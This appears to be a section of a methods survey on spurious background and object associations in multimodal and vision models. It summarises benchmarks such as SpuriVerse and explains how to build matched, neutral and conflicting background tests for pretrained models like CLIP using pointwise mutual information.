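Multimodal language models answer written questions about images, so their mistakes are not limited to a fixed list of classes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark for these models from GPT-4o's 11,225 errors on 55,911 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these errors to 194 that a misleading association could explain, such as answering that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella in the sun.

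For each case, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. They tested 15 models in total, and the table shows the accuracy of five of them on the generated images with the feature and on ordinary questions from the original benchmarks.

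| Model | With misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 51.45% | 82.02% |
| o3 | 50.00% | 85.48% |
| GPT-4o | 47.02% | 82.74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.42% | 78.79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.60% | 80.56% |
| Guessing | 40.70% | 40.70% |

These scores show that such failures exist, but not how common they are, because Yang and colleagues chose the cases for their difficulty and used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the selection. The two columns also contain different questions. Comparing the same questions with and without the feature would be cleaner, but Yang and colleagues used that comparison to select the cases. The newest models tested, o3 and o4-mini, are from April 2025, so the scores do not describe the models of late 2026.

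SpuriVerse is closest to the systematic shift test, because a familiar feature points to a wrong answer. But the background is the misleading feature in only a fairly small share of cases. In about 70% of them, it is an object that often accompanies the answer or one that dominates the picture.

Asking GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering raised its accuracy on the generated images from 42.90% to 58.06%. Accuracy rose more, from 35.20% to 78.40%, when Yang and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images of some cases and tested it on original photographs from other cases. The trained model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, which fits the objection that the same associations are often useful.

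*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) combines surprising images with misleading text. In one example, the question is what people usually heat in a microwave, the picture shows ice cream, and the text points to leftovers. Another category shows objects in unusual surroundings. A wrong answer could come from the text, the scene or the wording of the question, since "usually" encourages an answer from general knowledge. The benchmark also has a prompt without the text, which is better for studying the effect of the scene.

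### Adapting the tests to a pretrained model

If a researcher cannot establish which backgrounds a model has seen, the tests can instead use how strongly objects and backgrounds are associated. For example, a researcher might want to know whether CLIP distinguishes ptarmigans from prairie chickens by the birds or by their surroundings. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses these two similar-looking birds in its experiments.

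Peng and colleagues measure association by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, z) = log(p(x, z) / (p(x) × p(z)))

The value is 0 if object x and background z occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often and negative if less often. Peng and colleagues found that this measure correlates with differences in CLIP's accuracy on pictures of women and men with various objects, which supports using it here.

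For an invented example, suppose that 500 of a million captions mention ptarmigans, 40,000 mention snow and 300 mention both. The PMI is then

log(0.0003 / (0.0005 × 0.04)) = log 15 ≈ 2.7.

Similar counts for the other combinations might give these values:

| Bird | Snow | Grass | Gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan | 2.7 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Prairie chicken | −1.6 | 2.3 | 0 |

For ptarmigans, snow is the matched background and grass is the conflicting one. For prairie chickens, the two are reversed. Gravel is neutral for both.

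Captions are an imperfect guide because people may not mention snow when it is obvious in the picture, and the negative values may depend on a handful of captions. If the training data are private, the researcher can show the model scenes without birds and record which name it scores highest. This measures what the model has learned, but testing the same model that was used to choose the backgrounds would exaggerate the effect. It is safer to choose them with one group of models and test another, as Li did when searching for hard pairings.

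The researcher then pastes each bird onto snow, grass and gravel at the same size and position. If accuracy were 92% on matched backgrounds, 84% on neutral ones and 61% on conflicting ones, it would fall 8 points when the background gave no clue to the class and another 23 when the background was typical of a different class. Because the matched images are pasted too, they also control for the effect of pasting.

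It is better to report results for each class separately. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that the effect of misleading cues varies greatly between classes and that different models tend to be vulnerable on the same classes (average correlation 0.69). Testing every class on every background, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) does with 33 classes, prevents one class from getting only the difficult scenes. Testing on natural photographs can then show whether the result depends on pasting.

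A neutral background is hard to find when there are many classes. With the 1,000 ImageNet names as possible answers, almost every scene will favour at least one class. Gravel, for example, may favour neither of these two birds but suggest a lizard.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* restores some control by training the model further on photographs in which each animal appears on only one background. For instance, every ptarmigan might be on snow and every prairie chicken on grass. The test then includes the reverse pairings, which are absent from the new training data but may appear in the original web data.

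This training set has no minority group, so the background predicts the class as well as the bird does. The test therefore shows whether earlier training has led the model to rely on the bird more than the background.

Of the four tests, systematic shift carries over best to photographs and pretrained models, because it needs only a background associated with the wrong class. A pretrained model may have already seen that combination of object and background, so its score measures how well it resists a misleading association rather than how well it handles a new combination. The in-distribution test can use matched backgrounds, or photographs in the proportions that users expect to encounter. For semantic anomalies, the researcher has to specify whether "unknown" means absent from the list of answers or absent from the training data.

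The non-systematic test has to change the most. It uses neutral backgrounds instead of unseen ones, so it now measures how well the model recognises objects without a helpful scene rather than how well it handles novelty. Testing for novelty still requires a training set that the researcher can search or control.
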